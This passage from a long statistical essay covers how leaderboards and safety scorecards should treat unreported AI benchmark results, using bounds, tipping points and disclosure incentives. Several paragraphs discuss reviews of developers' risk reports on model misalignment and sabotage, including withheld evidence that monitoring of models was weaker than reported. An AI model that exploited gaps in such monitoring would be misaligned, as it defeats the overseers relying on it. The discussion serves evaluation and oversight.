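An analyst without an instrument or outside test results can still work out which rankings are possible. B is missing only its score on Z, which must lie between 0 and 100. With a 0, B averages (75 + 70 + 60 + 0) ÷ 4 = 51.3, and with a 100 it averages 76.3. These are B's worst-case bounds, and they hold whatever its developer's reason for leaving Z out.

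B's rank is uncertain because A's average of 65 and C's average of 55 both fall within B's possible range. D is missing two scores and could average anywhere from 30 to 80. The only certain result among the four models is that A beats C, and those are the two models with no missing scores.

The economist Charles Manski has promoted this way of handling missing data since 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that the range for a proportion is exactly as wide as the share of the data that is missing. The same reasoning applied to a leaderboard average gives:

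width of the range = weight of the missing tests × (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For B this is 0.25 × 100, or 25 points. Unlike sampling error, this uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data. Adding 1,000 questions to Z would make the scores of A and C more precise, but B's range would still be 25 points wide. If the missing benchmark has no maximum score, such as one scored in dollars earned, B's average has no upper bound.

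Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but abandoned them for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data show, and that stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusions less credible. It is therefore sensible to start with no assumptions and add them one at a time.

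### Assuming that missing scores are disappointing

Suppose a missing score is never better than the prediction from the model's reported scores. This is plausible if developers mostly withhold bad results. The prediction for B on Z was 48.3, so B now averages at most 63.3 and must rank below A. It could still be on either side of C. The table applies the same assumption to D:

| Assumption about missing scores | A | B | C | D | Certain results |
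|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 51.3–76.3 | 55 | 30–80 | A beats C |
| No better than predicted | 65 | 51.3–63.3 | 55 | 30–50.2 | A is first and D is last |
| Exactly as predicted | 65 | 63.3 | 55 | 50.2 | A, B, C, D |

With one mild assumption, five of the six pairs are settled instead of one. The assumption also works well under selective reporting, which tends to make predictions too high. A ceiling that is too high makes the range wider than necessary, but the true score is still below it.

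The assumption doesn't fit every missing score, though. D's developer skipped Y and Z because of their cost, so D's scores there could as easily have been above the predictions as below them. The actual scores were 45 and 35, against predictions of 45.8 and 35, so the ceiling held by luck.

A developer might also withhold a score because a high result raises security concerns. For example, publishing an alarmingly high score on a test of breaking into computer systems could attract people who want to misuse the model. The predicted score would then be a better lower bound than upper bound on the missing score.

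A developer that hides bad results may judge them against a rival's score rather than a statistical prediction. It might withhold a 52 because a rival scored 60, even if the 52 beats the prediction. Under the selection model described earlier, with a correlation of 0.5, about one missing score in six would beat its prediction on a test that 90% of developers report, and nearly half would on a test that only 10% report.

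So A is certain to rank above B only if the ceiling is exactly right. B would overtake A if it scored above 55 on Z, only 6.7 points more than predicted. BenchPress's median error on published scores was 4.6 points.

Real tables contain both informative and non-informative gaps. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* develops bounds for studies with this problem, and a simple version works for leaderboards. Suppose a model averages 60 on 10 of 20 tests and is predicted to score 60 on each of the 10 it is missing. If its developer could have withheld all ten because the model scored as low as 0 on them, the true average could be as low as 30. If we assume that the developer withheld at most two and that the other eight match their predictions, the average is at least 54.

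An instrument can also narrow the range, without the bell curves that Heckman's method assumes. In the earlier example of a lottery for free test runs, the winners published 90% of their scores, with an average of 60.6. The missing 10% could all be zeros or all be hundreds, so the winners' true average is between 54.5 and 64.5. The winners were picked at random, so apart from sampling error, the same range applies to the average for all the models.

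Comparing several groups can narrow the range further. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' chances of survival lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%.

### How wrong would the prediction have to be?

Another approach is to find how far off the predicted score would have to be to change the ranking. Statisticians subtract an amount called delta from the predicted score, recalculate the result, and repeat this with other values of delta. The value at which the conclusion changes is the tipping point.

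| Delta | B's score on Z | B's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.7 | 55 | 65 | B ties with A |
| 0 | 48.3 | 63.3 | B is second |
| 10 | 38.3 | 60.8 | B is second |
| 20 | 28.3 | 58.3 | B is second |
| 33.3 | 15 | 55 | B ties with C |

B's lead over C looks safe. The hidden score of 35 was 13.3 points below the prediction, already a bad miss, and B would lose its lead only if the miss were 2.5 times as large, or 33.3 points. That is about four standard deviations, if BenchPress's errors are a guide. But those errors come from published scores, so misses on withheld scores could be larger.

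Subtracting a fixed number of points can give impossible scores, such as −8 when the predicted score is 12 and the delta is 20. For yes-or-no outcomes, the US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) suggests shifting the log-odds instead, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. On this scale, B would fall behind C only if its odds of a right answer on Z were about 5.3 times lower than predicted.

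When both models in a comparison have gaps, each needs its own delta. B leads D by 13.1 points if every prediction is right. If B's hidden score is 30 points worse than predicted, D would still need to be more than 11.3 points better than predicted on both Y and Z to overtake it. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes a two-way analysis of this kind used in the evoke and evoke+ trials, in which analysts add penalties to the imputed results until the trial's conclusion changes.

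Yang and Chen's calculation of how many hidden model versions a lead can survive is also a tipping-point analysis. They compare it to Robert Rosenthal's 1979 "file-drawer number", the number of unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

### What guidance on clinical trials recommends

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial, perhaps because the treatment isn't working. The National Research Council panel warned that the data can never rule out a link between dropping out and how well the treatment was working. It therefore recommended requiring sensitivity analysis in trial reports.

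The panel found no consensus on how to turn such an analysis into a decision, but it described three options:

- Report the highest and lowest estimates over a plausible range of deltas.
- Find the deltas that would overturn the main conclusion, and call the result equivocal if any of them are plausible.
- Average over the deltas, if there is reliable prior information about their size.

It also advised giving little weight to extreme assumptions. By that standard, the possibility that B scored 0 on Z shouldn't stop anyone from ranking B above C.

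The FDA's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) lists tipping-point analysis as one way to check a result. It recommends that researchers specify their sensitivity analyses in advance and vary assumptions in a structured way, because changing several at once makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Leaderboards would also benefit from fixing the method in advance, since an analyst who chooses the range of deltas after seeing the ranking can make almost any lead look safe or fragile.

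Some trials follow this advice. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of therapies for people who have lost language abilities, says the researchers will treat the results as equivocal if plausible deltas can overturn them.

What counts as plausible is a matter of judgement. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which deals with patients' own reports of their health, calls a result stable if the tipping point is more than 10 points away, sensitive if it is 5 to 10 points away, and unstable if it is less than 5 points away. These cut-offs are for a simulated example in which the residuals have a standard deviation of about 8 points, close to the 8.2 implied by BenchPress's intervals. B's lead over C would count as stable, and A's lead over B, at 6.7 points, would count as sensitive. The paper tells researchers to set their own cut-offs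 according to the smallest difference that matters to patients.

The National Research Council also listed signs that missing data have ruined a trial. These include a share of missing data two or three times the difference in success rates between the groups, different amounts of missing data in each group, and no record of why the data are missing. Most public tables of AI scores show all three. In the filtered May matrix, nearly 77% of the cells are empty, while top models are often only a few points apart.

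### Why the ranges widen so quickly

If a model averages 70 out of 100 on half its tests and has no scores on the rest, its true average could be anywhere from 35 to 85. Worst-case bounds can't separate two models that each lack half their scores, even if one averages 98 on its reported tests and the other averages 5. The first model's true average could be as low as 49, and the second's could be as high as 52.5.

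When two models each lack the same share of their scores, the lead needed for a certain result is 100 × missing share ÷ reported share:

| Share of scores missing from each model | Lead needed on reported scores |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 42.9 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

Worst-case bounds alone are therefore useful only for nearly full tables. Assumptions about the missing scores narrow the range a great deal. If the first model's missing scores are predicted to average 60, and none is higher than predicted, the model's overall average is between 35 and 65. If we also assume that none is more than 15 points below its prediction, the range is 57.5 to 65.

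Some plausible assumptions are wrong, however. B scored 35 on Z, so we would be wrong to assume that it scored at least C's 40 because it beat C on every test they both reported.

### Showing ranges instead of a single order

A leaderboard could print a range of possible ranks beside each model. If missing scores are no better than predicted, A is 1st, B and C are each 2nd or 3rd, and D is 4th. But two models' ranges can overlap even when we know which model ranks higher. With no assumptions about the missing scores, A could be anywhere from 1st to 3rd and C anywhere from 2nd to 4th, although A certainly beats C.

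A partial order avoids this by ranking one model above another only where the data and assumptions determine their order. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment* (2024) displays one for language models as a Hasse diagram, in which lines connect each model to those ranked directly below it. In the four-model example, A would be at the top, with lines down to B and C side by side, and a line from each of them down to D. This diagram allows only two of the 24 possible rankings of four models. With no assumptions, the diagram would have a single line from A to C and allow 12. Himmi and colleagues also start from the full rankings compatible with each test's results, but average them into one order, so readers can't see how many were possible.

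The rank intervals in recent papers on leaderboards mostly cover uncertainty from sources other than missing scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate the ranks a model might get on a new task, allowing for noise and for differences between tasks. Their method assumes that every model took every task. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the chance that each model would take each rank on a fresh set of tasks. A model could have a narrow interval of either kind even if its rank depends on which test results its developer chose to report.

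In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) give missing scores their full range. They compare versions of a model by having another language model score their answers from 1 to 10. When the judge's score is unavailable, they calculate the result with the missing score at 1 and at 10 and report both limits, instead of recording a 0 or filling in an estimate. If two versions gave the same answer, the unknown score is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The missing scores come from refusals and failed calls to the judge, and affect single answers instead of whole benchmarks, which helps keep the ranges narrow.

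*SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, used a weaker check. It lacked 232 outputs, or 1.15% of the total, and averaged the rest. It then recalculated the ranking using only the scenarios that every model had completed. Seven models changed rank, but each stayed within its published rank interval. Neither calculation accounts for missing outputs that would have been unusually good or bad. The gaps were concentrated in a few places. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, so on a scale from 0 to 100, the worst-case range for that part of its score would be about 29 points wide.

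## How should a safety scorecard treat a test that was not reported?

Ranking a model a few places too high on a leaderboard usually does little harm. But a company may use a safety scorecard to decide whether to release a model, or a hospital may use one to decide whether to buy it. Approving a dangerous model can get people hurt, which is much worse than the time and money wasted by rejecting a safe one.

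Good safety results in one area also can't make up for bad results in another. A model that refuses every dangerous request in nine areas and none in a tenth averages 90%, but it can still cause harm in the tenth. The person making the decision needs to see that failure, and most of the methods so far estimate an average or an overall ability, which can hide it.

Many safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, so a low score on them is reassuring. Filling blanks with zero would therefore make an untested model look like the safest in the table, whereas on a mathematics test it lowers a model's result for the omission.

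Anthropic made a similar mistake in its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. If nine people in a survey of ten answer no and one doesn't answer, the share who would say yes could be as high as 10%. Reporting it as 0% assumes that the missing answer would also have been no, the reassuring answer.

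METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A missing result can therefore leave a correct conclusion without adequate support, so a scorecard used for approvals has to assess both the conclusion and the support for it.

### How many safety results are missing

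None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in release announcements addressed safety. This count exaggerates the gap in safety reporting because it excludes system cards, where developers publish most of their safety results.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the system cards and technical reports of six large developers. They distinguish two kinds of test. A pre-mitigation test measures what a model can do without safeguards, ideally using a version that never refuses. A post-mitigation test measures how the model behaves with its safeguards in place. They found the following, mostly for models from 2024:

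| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported as thresholds crossed or not | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence that doesn't specify the version | Same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Not reported | Brief |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

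Only OpenAI reported both kinds in detail. The table shows what developers can leave out, but their reporting may well have improved since then, so it is weaker evidence of what is missing today.

Several of these entries are hard to classify as filled or blank. Google wrote that Gemini refused more often than earlier models but gave no rate, so nobody could check the result against a pass mark. Outside testers didn't fill many of the gaps, since they mostly tested models with safeguards on. The UK's AI Safety Institute published findings on four leading models but didn't name them, so an analyst wouldn't know which rows of the scorecard the findings belong in.

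A cell can also contain a number that measures the wrong thing. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of those. It would score 30%, and a reader who took that as its full capability would underestimate what an attacker could do with the model after removing the refusals.

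Whether a blank matters depends on the decision. Bowen and colleagues argue that both kinds of result are needed, because people can bypass or remove safeguards, and because a model with no dangerous capabilities may be safe even if it refuses nothing. Their reasoning implies that one missing result can block some decisions and not others:

| Known result | Missing result | Offer the model through a controlled service? | Release its weights? |
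|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refusals | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Dangerous capability | Refusals | Can't tell | No |
| Reliable refusals | Capability | Can't tell, since safeguards may fail | Can't tell |
| Frequent compliance | Capability | Can't tell | Can't tell |

In the second row, the missing refusal test doesn't affect the decision whether to release the weights, because users could remove the safeguards anyway, but it leaves the decision about a controlled service completely open. The first row includes "probably" because tests can miss capabilities that better prompting would bring out.

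Documentation is also patchy for models with downloadable weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, a page that describes the model, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Probably far fewer had usable test results, because many safety sections only warn that the model may produce harmful content and don't describe any test.

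The amount of safety documentation for a model depended mainly on its developer. Meta and Google wrote more and Alibaba's Qwen team wrote less, while a model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. A buyer therefore can't assume that a popular model has better documentation. A short model card is also weak evidence that a model did badly if its developer writes short cards for all its models.

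The number of blanks also depends on where people look. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. They didn't count Alibaba's policy for Qwen because it doesn't appear in the model cards or licences. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting that policy would have raised the figure to about 40%.

### How existing scorecards count a blank

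The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in 2023 by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. A developer gets no point for anything it doesn't disclose. This is correct for a transparency index, because disclosure is what it measures. But a developer can get a point by publishing a terrible safety result and miss one by keeping an excellent result private, so the total doesn't measure safety.

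The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The experts use their judgement to weigh the evidence collected on each company, so there is no fixed penalty for a missing test. This lets them treat a small company that couldn't afford a test differently from a large one that stopped publishing it. But a reader can't tell how much of a low grade comes from bad results and how much from missing ones.

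Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, has included a table of which developers report which responsible-AI benchmarks. The table leaves unreported benchmarks blank and doesn't combine each row into a grade. This avoids scoring the blanks, but someone who has to approve or reject a model still has to decide what they mean.

### When an evaluator read the withheld evidence

For capability benchmarks, the evidence on whether withheld results are worse comes mostly from outside tests. For safety, there is more direct evidence because some developers have let METR read unpublished material. For example, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

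The clearest case so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which was based on the internal version of a report Anthropic had published in August. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer doesn't want, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

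The withheld evidence was worse than the reported evidence, as critics of selective reporting would expect. It lowered the reviewers' opinion of one safeguard, monitoring, but didn't change their overall verdict. A scorecard that graded monitoring separately should have lowered that grade, while one that showed only the overall level of risk would have stayed the same.

Withheld safety evidence is probably worse on average than published evidence, even when the developer is completely honest, because the most sensitive evidence also tends to be the most unfavourable. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged gaps in the company's monitoring but left out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. It is fairly safe to publish what monitoring catches, but not how to get past it. Alarmingly high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities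 can also be unsafe to publish.

In a second, more ambiguous case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions didn't simply hide bad news.

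The August report told the public that AI wasn't yet speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Below 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but anyone planning precautions for a factor of 2 would react very differently to them.

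METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from any exceptions noted in the report, none of them had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. METR (2026) also had unpublished evidence when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

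Developers also publish some very unflattering facts. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons filters off for about eleven months of chats with contractors, 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The October case is good evidence that withheld safety evidence can be worse, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens. The withheld material consisted of examples, not benchmark scores, so we can't use it to estimate how many points to subtract from a prediction. Most of the comparisons also come from one company that chose to give an evaluator access, and companies that refuse might have more to hide.

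Even these reviews could be a selected sample. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, which is somewhat reassuring, but the public might never hear about a review that a developer vetoed.

### Can capability scores predict safety scores?

If safety improved reliably with capability, an analyst could fill in a missing safety score as BenchPress fills in a missing mathematics score. BenchPress's accuracy can't be used to judge how well this would work for safety scores, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it mostly on mathematics, coding, agentic and knowledge benchmarks. They also warn that a benchmark can still be needed when its score is predictable, because running it can show where a model fails.

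The best-known study of how closely models' safety benchmark scores follow their general capability is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues. It found that scores on some benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, followed capability closely. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, were also strongly related to capability but in the opposite direction, with more capable models looking more dangerous. Scores on other benchmarks, such as tests of social bias, were much less closely related to capability.

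No single rule works for every unreported safety test, because "safety" covers several kinds of measurement. As expected, a model's dangerous knowledge increases with its general knowledge. But whether the model outputs that knowledge when asked depends on how its developer trained it and which filters are applied.

Capability scores alone are not enough to predict how often a model refuses dangerous requests. As Bowen and colleagues define it, a pre-mitigation model should be at least as capable as the released version on ordinary tasks, but it refuses nothing. Two versions of a model could both score 80 on mathematics and 75 on coding while one refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the other refuses none. Any method that predicts refusal rates from those two scores must give both versions the same prediction, so it will be off by at least 49 percentage points for one of them.

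Correlations that sound high also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the correlation between capability and a safety score is r, the typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of the scores. Suppose the safety scores have a standard deviation of 13 points:

| Correlation with capability | Standard deviation of the prediction errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 points |
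| 0.3 | 12.4 points |
| 0.8 | 7.8 points |
| 0.95 | 4.1 points |

A correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error by only 40%. As with capability benchmarks, the correlation is probably lower among models that someone might choose between.

Prediction is still useful for deciding what to test. If a model's general scores are high enough to predict that it probably has dangerous biological knowledge, that is a good reason to run the biology test before release. Reliable refusals by other capable models are a much weaker reason to skip the refusal test.

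### A pass mark with two blanks

Suppose a buyer requires models to refuse at least 90% of the dangerous requests on a new test. Models A and C have published their results. B's developer ran the test and kept a bad result private, while D's developer never ran it. The analyst predicts the missing rates from the models' true abilities and the pattern in A and C, under which each extra point of ability adds 0.4 points:

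| Model | True refusal rate | Published rate | Blank as failure | Blank as unknown | Blank as prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 78% | – | Fail | Undecided | Pass (96%) |
| C | 94% | 94% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | 95% | – | Fail | Undecided | Pass (92%) |

Only B should fail. Counting blanks as failures would reject both B and D, even though D would have passed. Predicting the missing results would pass both models, including B. Leaving the results unknown avoids both mistakes, but the buyer still doesn't have a decision on either model.

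Which approach is best depends on the costs. Say that approving an unsafe model costs ten times as much as rejecting a safe one. If p is the chance that a model fails the test, the buyer should approve it without further testing only when:

p × 10 < (1 − p) × 1

This requires p to be below 1/11, or about 9%. B's predicted rate is 6 points above the pass mark. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points (about what a correlation of 0.8 gives in the table above), B has a 23% chance of failing. So the buyer shouldn't approve B, even though it is predicted to pass.

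No predicted rate could be high enough, because bringing the chance of failure down to 9% would require a prediction nearly 11 points above the pass mark, or just over 100%. This calculation is a little too strict, since errors usually shrink near the top of the scale, but it shows why prediction works badly for a demanding safety requirement. The same prediction might be adequate for placing B between A and C on a leaderboard.

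The buyer can also pay for the test. Taking the cost of rejecting a safe model as 1, the expected costs for B are:

| Decision about B | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Approve it now | 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 |
| Reject it now | 0.77 × 1 = 0.77 |
| Run the test first, at a price of 0.2 | 0.2 |

Testing is the cheapest option if it is accurate and costs less than 0.77. If nobody can run the test, rejection is the better choice.

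It helps to keep the record separate from the decision. D's entry should read "unknown", because "fail" would be false and could mislead someone with a different pass mark. The buyer can still refuse to approve any model with an unknown result. Similarly, a regulator refuses to approve a new drug when the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is safe, without declaring the drug poisonous.

This is too strict for some purposes. If the test concerns mildly rude answers, wrongly rejecting a model may be as bad as wrongly approving one. The limit for p is then 50%, and the predictions for both B and D would be good enough to act on. The prediction for B would still be wrong, but the buyer has decided to accept errors of that kind.

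### What the label on a blank should convey

The calculation for B used a 23% chance of failure, on the assumption that the blank is unrelated to the result. A label giving the reason for the blank could change that percentage a lot.

Suppose that a developer who runs the test publishes 90% of passing results and 10% of failing ones. Suppose also that one developer in five runs it, for reasons unrelated to how its model would do. Bayes' rule then gives B's chance of failing, both for the pass mark of 90% and for a more lenient one of 80%:

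| What the scorecard says about B | Pass mark of 90% | Pass mark of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Not run | 23% | 2.3% |
| No explanation for the blank | 26% | 2.7% |
| Run but not published | 73% | 17% |

An unexplained blank is only weak evidence of failure here because most developers don't run the test. If four in five ran it, the same blank would raise B's estimated chance of failing the stricter mark to 49%.

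At the lenient mark, the label changes the decision. If B's developer didn't run the test, the chance of failure is 2.3%, well below the buyer's 9% limit, so the buyer would approve B. The chance rises to 17% if the developer ran the test and withheld the result, and the buyer would then have to test B or reject it. B's true rate is 78%, so approving it would have been a mistake at either mark.

**Not run** is the least informative label, but it still matters when a developer's own policy commits it to running the test before release. Skipping the test then breaks that commitment, whatever the score would have been. Developers can also easily abuse the label by not running tests they expect to do badly on. If a developer starts a test and stops after a few discouraging questions, the scorecard should count that trial as a run.

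If a test was **run but not published**, the scorecard should also give the reason. A developer might have good security reasons to withhold the questions it asked a model about weapons, but it can usually still say whether the model passed. Anthropic did roughly this in its reports for Claude 3 and 3.5, which stated whether the models had crossed certain thresholds. Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers disclose at least that much and give government bodies any details that are too sensitive to publish.

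METR's redaction statements are another useful model. For its November reviews, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This tells readers whether something is missing and whether it mattered, without revealing confidential material. A scorecard entry that reads "Withheld, but an independent reviewer saw it and it didn't change the conclusion" is far more reassuring than a dash.

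**Not applicable** should mean that the model can't produce the behaviour tested. A text-only model can't generate a dangerous image, so its missing score on an image test is harmless. But the label has to apply to a particular version, since a model can gain image input after release, as Qwen3.7 Max did.

Some tests are applicable but illegal to run. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to generate in the United States even to test a model. Developers say they therefore either test harmless stand-ins or avoid such testing altogether. Organisations that receive reports of abuse material can legally hold it, but they can't test models' ability to generate it. Law enforcement can, though it may lack the money or expertise.

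Experiments with harmless stand-ins can reveal part of the danger. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people wearing glasses. The generators could then produce blond people with glasses, although the training data contained no such picture. This suggests that removing illegal images from the training data may not be enough to prevent a model from generating them, because it might combine two things it learned from separate, legal images. The experiment doesn't measure how readily any particular commercial model would do so.

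For a case like this, "direct test unlawful" would be a more accurate entry than "not applicable", which would wrongly imply that there was no risk, or "fail", which would penalise a developer for obeying the law. The entry would be followed by the result of any stand-in test and a description of the safeguards. If policymakers set up secure testing by approved institutions, as Kale and colleagues propose, the result of a direct test could eventually replace the entry.

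Outsiders often can't assign these labels, as Agarwal and Jain found in their survey of Indian models. System cards don't help much because they have no common structure. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, expect this to confuse people comparing products. A scorecard's publisher can ask the developer why a result is missing, but should record who supplied the answer, since "not run, according to the developer" is weaker evidence than "not run, according to an auditor who checked the test logs". If nobody answers, the accurate label is "reason unknown".

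## Which scoring and reporting rules discourage omission?

Suppose B's developer has just seen the 35 on test Z and knows how the leaderboard treats gaps. If it publishes the score, B averages 60. If it withholds the score, the leaderboard uses a fill instead, and B's average changes by:

gain from withholding = weight of the test × (fill − true score)

Z has a weight of 1/4, so the rules from earlier sections give these results:

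| Rule for the gap | Fill on Z | B's average without Z | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 51.25 | −8.75 |
| Cohort median | 45 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Additive prediction | 48.3 | 63.3 | +3.3 |
| Half-blend | 56.7 | 65.4 | +5.4 |
| Own mean | 68.3 | 68.3 | +8.3 |

Withholding a score helps whenever the value filled in for it is higher than the true score. B's true score is 35, so only a filled-in value of 35 or less removes B's gain. The leaderboard's operators can't choose 35 on that basis, because they don't know the true score.

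Making the fill more accurate doesn't remove the incentive to omit low scores. Before running Z, B's developer would expect a score of about 48.3, the additive prediction, so it would expect to gain nothing by skipping the test. But after running it, the developer can report the score if it is higher than the fill and omit it otherwise. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, as BenchPress's intervals imply, this choice adds an average of 3.3 points on each test.

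A leaderboard could deliberately set the fill below the predicted score. At two standard deviations below, the fill on Z would be 31.9, so B's developer would do better to publish the 35. But D would get the same penalty on Y and Z, and its average would fall from 50.2 to 42, although its true mean is 50 and its developer hid nothing.

### Did the half-blend make full disclosure the best choice?

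When BenchLM introduced its half-blend, it said full disclosure was now the dominant strategy. That would mean a developer could never do better by withholding a score, whatever its own results or those its rivals published. B's gain of 5.4 points is a counterexample on raw scores, but BenchLM applied the rule to percentiles, so the claim needs testing on those too.

It fails there as well. If B's developer publishes the 35, B comes last of the three models with a score on Z, and its average percentile is 56.3. Withholding the 35 raises B to 71.9 under the half-blend. D also benefits from its gaps, getting 15.6 when it would average 0 if its developer ran and published the two missing tests, since it would come last on both.

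The half-blend gives developers of strong models less reason to omit results. If a model's average percentile is 80 and the cohort median is 50, its fill is 65, so its developer gains only by hiding results below 65. Under the reported-only average, the developer would gain by hiding anything below 80. But a weak model with an average percentile of 20 gets a fill of 35, so its developer gains by hiding even a typical result, which it had no reason to do under the reported-only average.

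### Rules that never reward a gap

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in college admissions and lending. Many American applicants take both main entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, and then decide whether to report one score or both. A college can't distinguish applicants who withhold a score from those who took only one test. The paper calls a rule truthful if leaving something out never improves an applicant's result.

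They tested such rules on credit applications from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted a fifth of the data at random to create innocent gaps. They then compared ordinary imputation with a truthful rule, in which each piece of information can only help an applicant and a blank adds nothing. These are the percentages of applicants classified correctly:

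| Data | Imputation, nobody hides anything | Imputation, applicants hide what hurts them | Truthful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9 | 72.3 | 80.5 |
| Germany | 65.9 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
| Poland | 78.3 | 50.3 | 77.3 |
| Taiwan | 69.7 | 50.1 | 66.7 |

With strategic applicants, imputation was little better than guessing in two of the four countries. The truthful rule was between 0.4 and 3 points less accurate than imputation was on honest applicants. Imputation did better in some of the other tests, where the filled-in values counted against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything. The experiment assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly, so it probably overstates how much real developers would exploit a leaderboard.

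Counting a blank as zero is a truthful rule for a leaderboard on which scores can't be negative, but truthful rules don't necessarily use bad results. Krishnaswamy and colleagues proved that every truthful accept-or-reject rule is equivalent to fixing several sets of requirements and accepting anyone who meets all the requirements in at least one set. Suppose a buyer accepts models that average at least 65 on W, X and Y, or at least 62 on all four tests. B qualifies on W, X and Y whether or not its developer publishes its 35 on Z, so hiding that score gains nothing, but only because the buyer ignores it.

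### If readers treat silence as bad news

Readers can also draw conclusions from a blank, and economists have studied how such inferences affect what sellers disclose. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may say nothing, or only "at least three", but can't lie. Buyers reason that a seller with six apples would have said "at least six", so they assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller said. The seller's best response is to state the exact number.

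We can replace the apples with scores. Five developers have run a test and scored 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Readers know that all five ran it, and know the range of scores but not who got which. They value a silent developer's model at the average of the scores still hidden:

| Scores still hidden | Readers' estimate for a silent developer | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 65 and 80 |
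| 20, 35, 50 | 35 | 50 |
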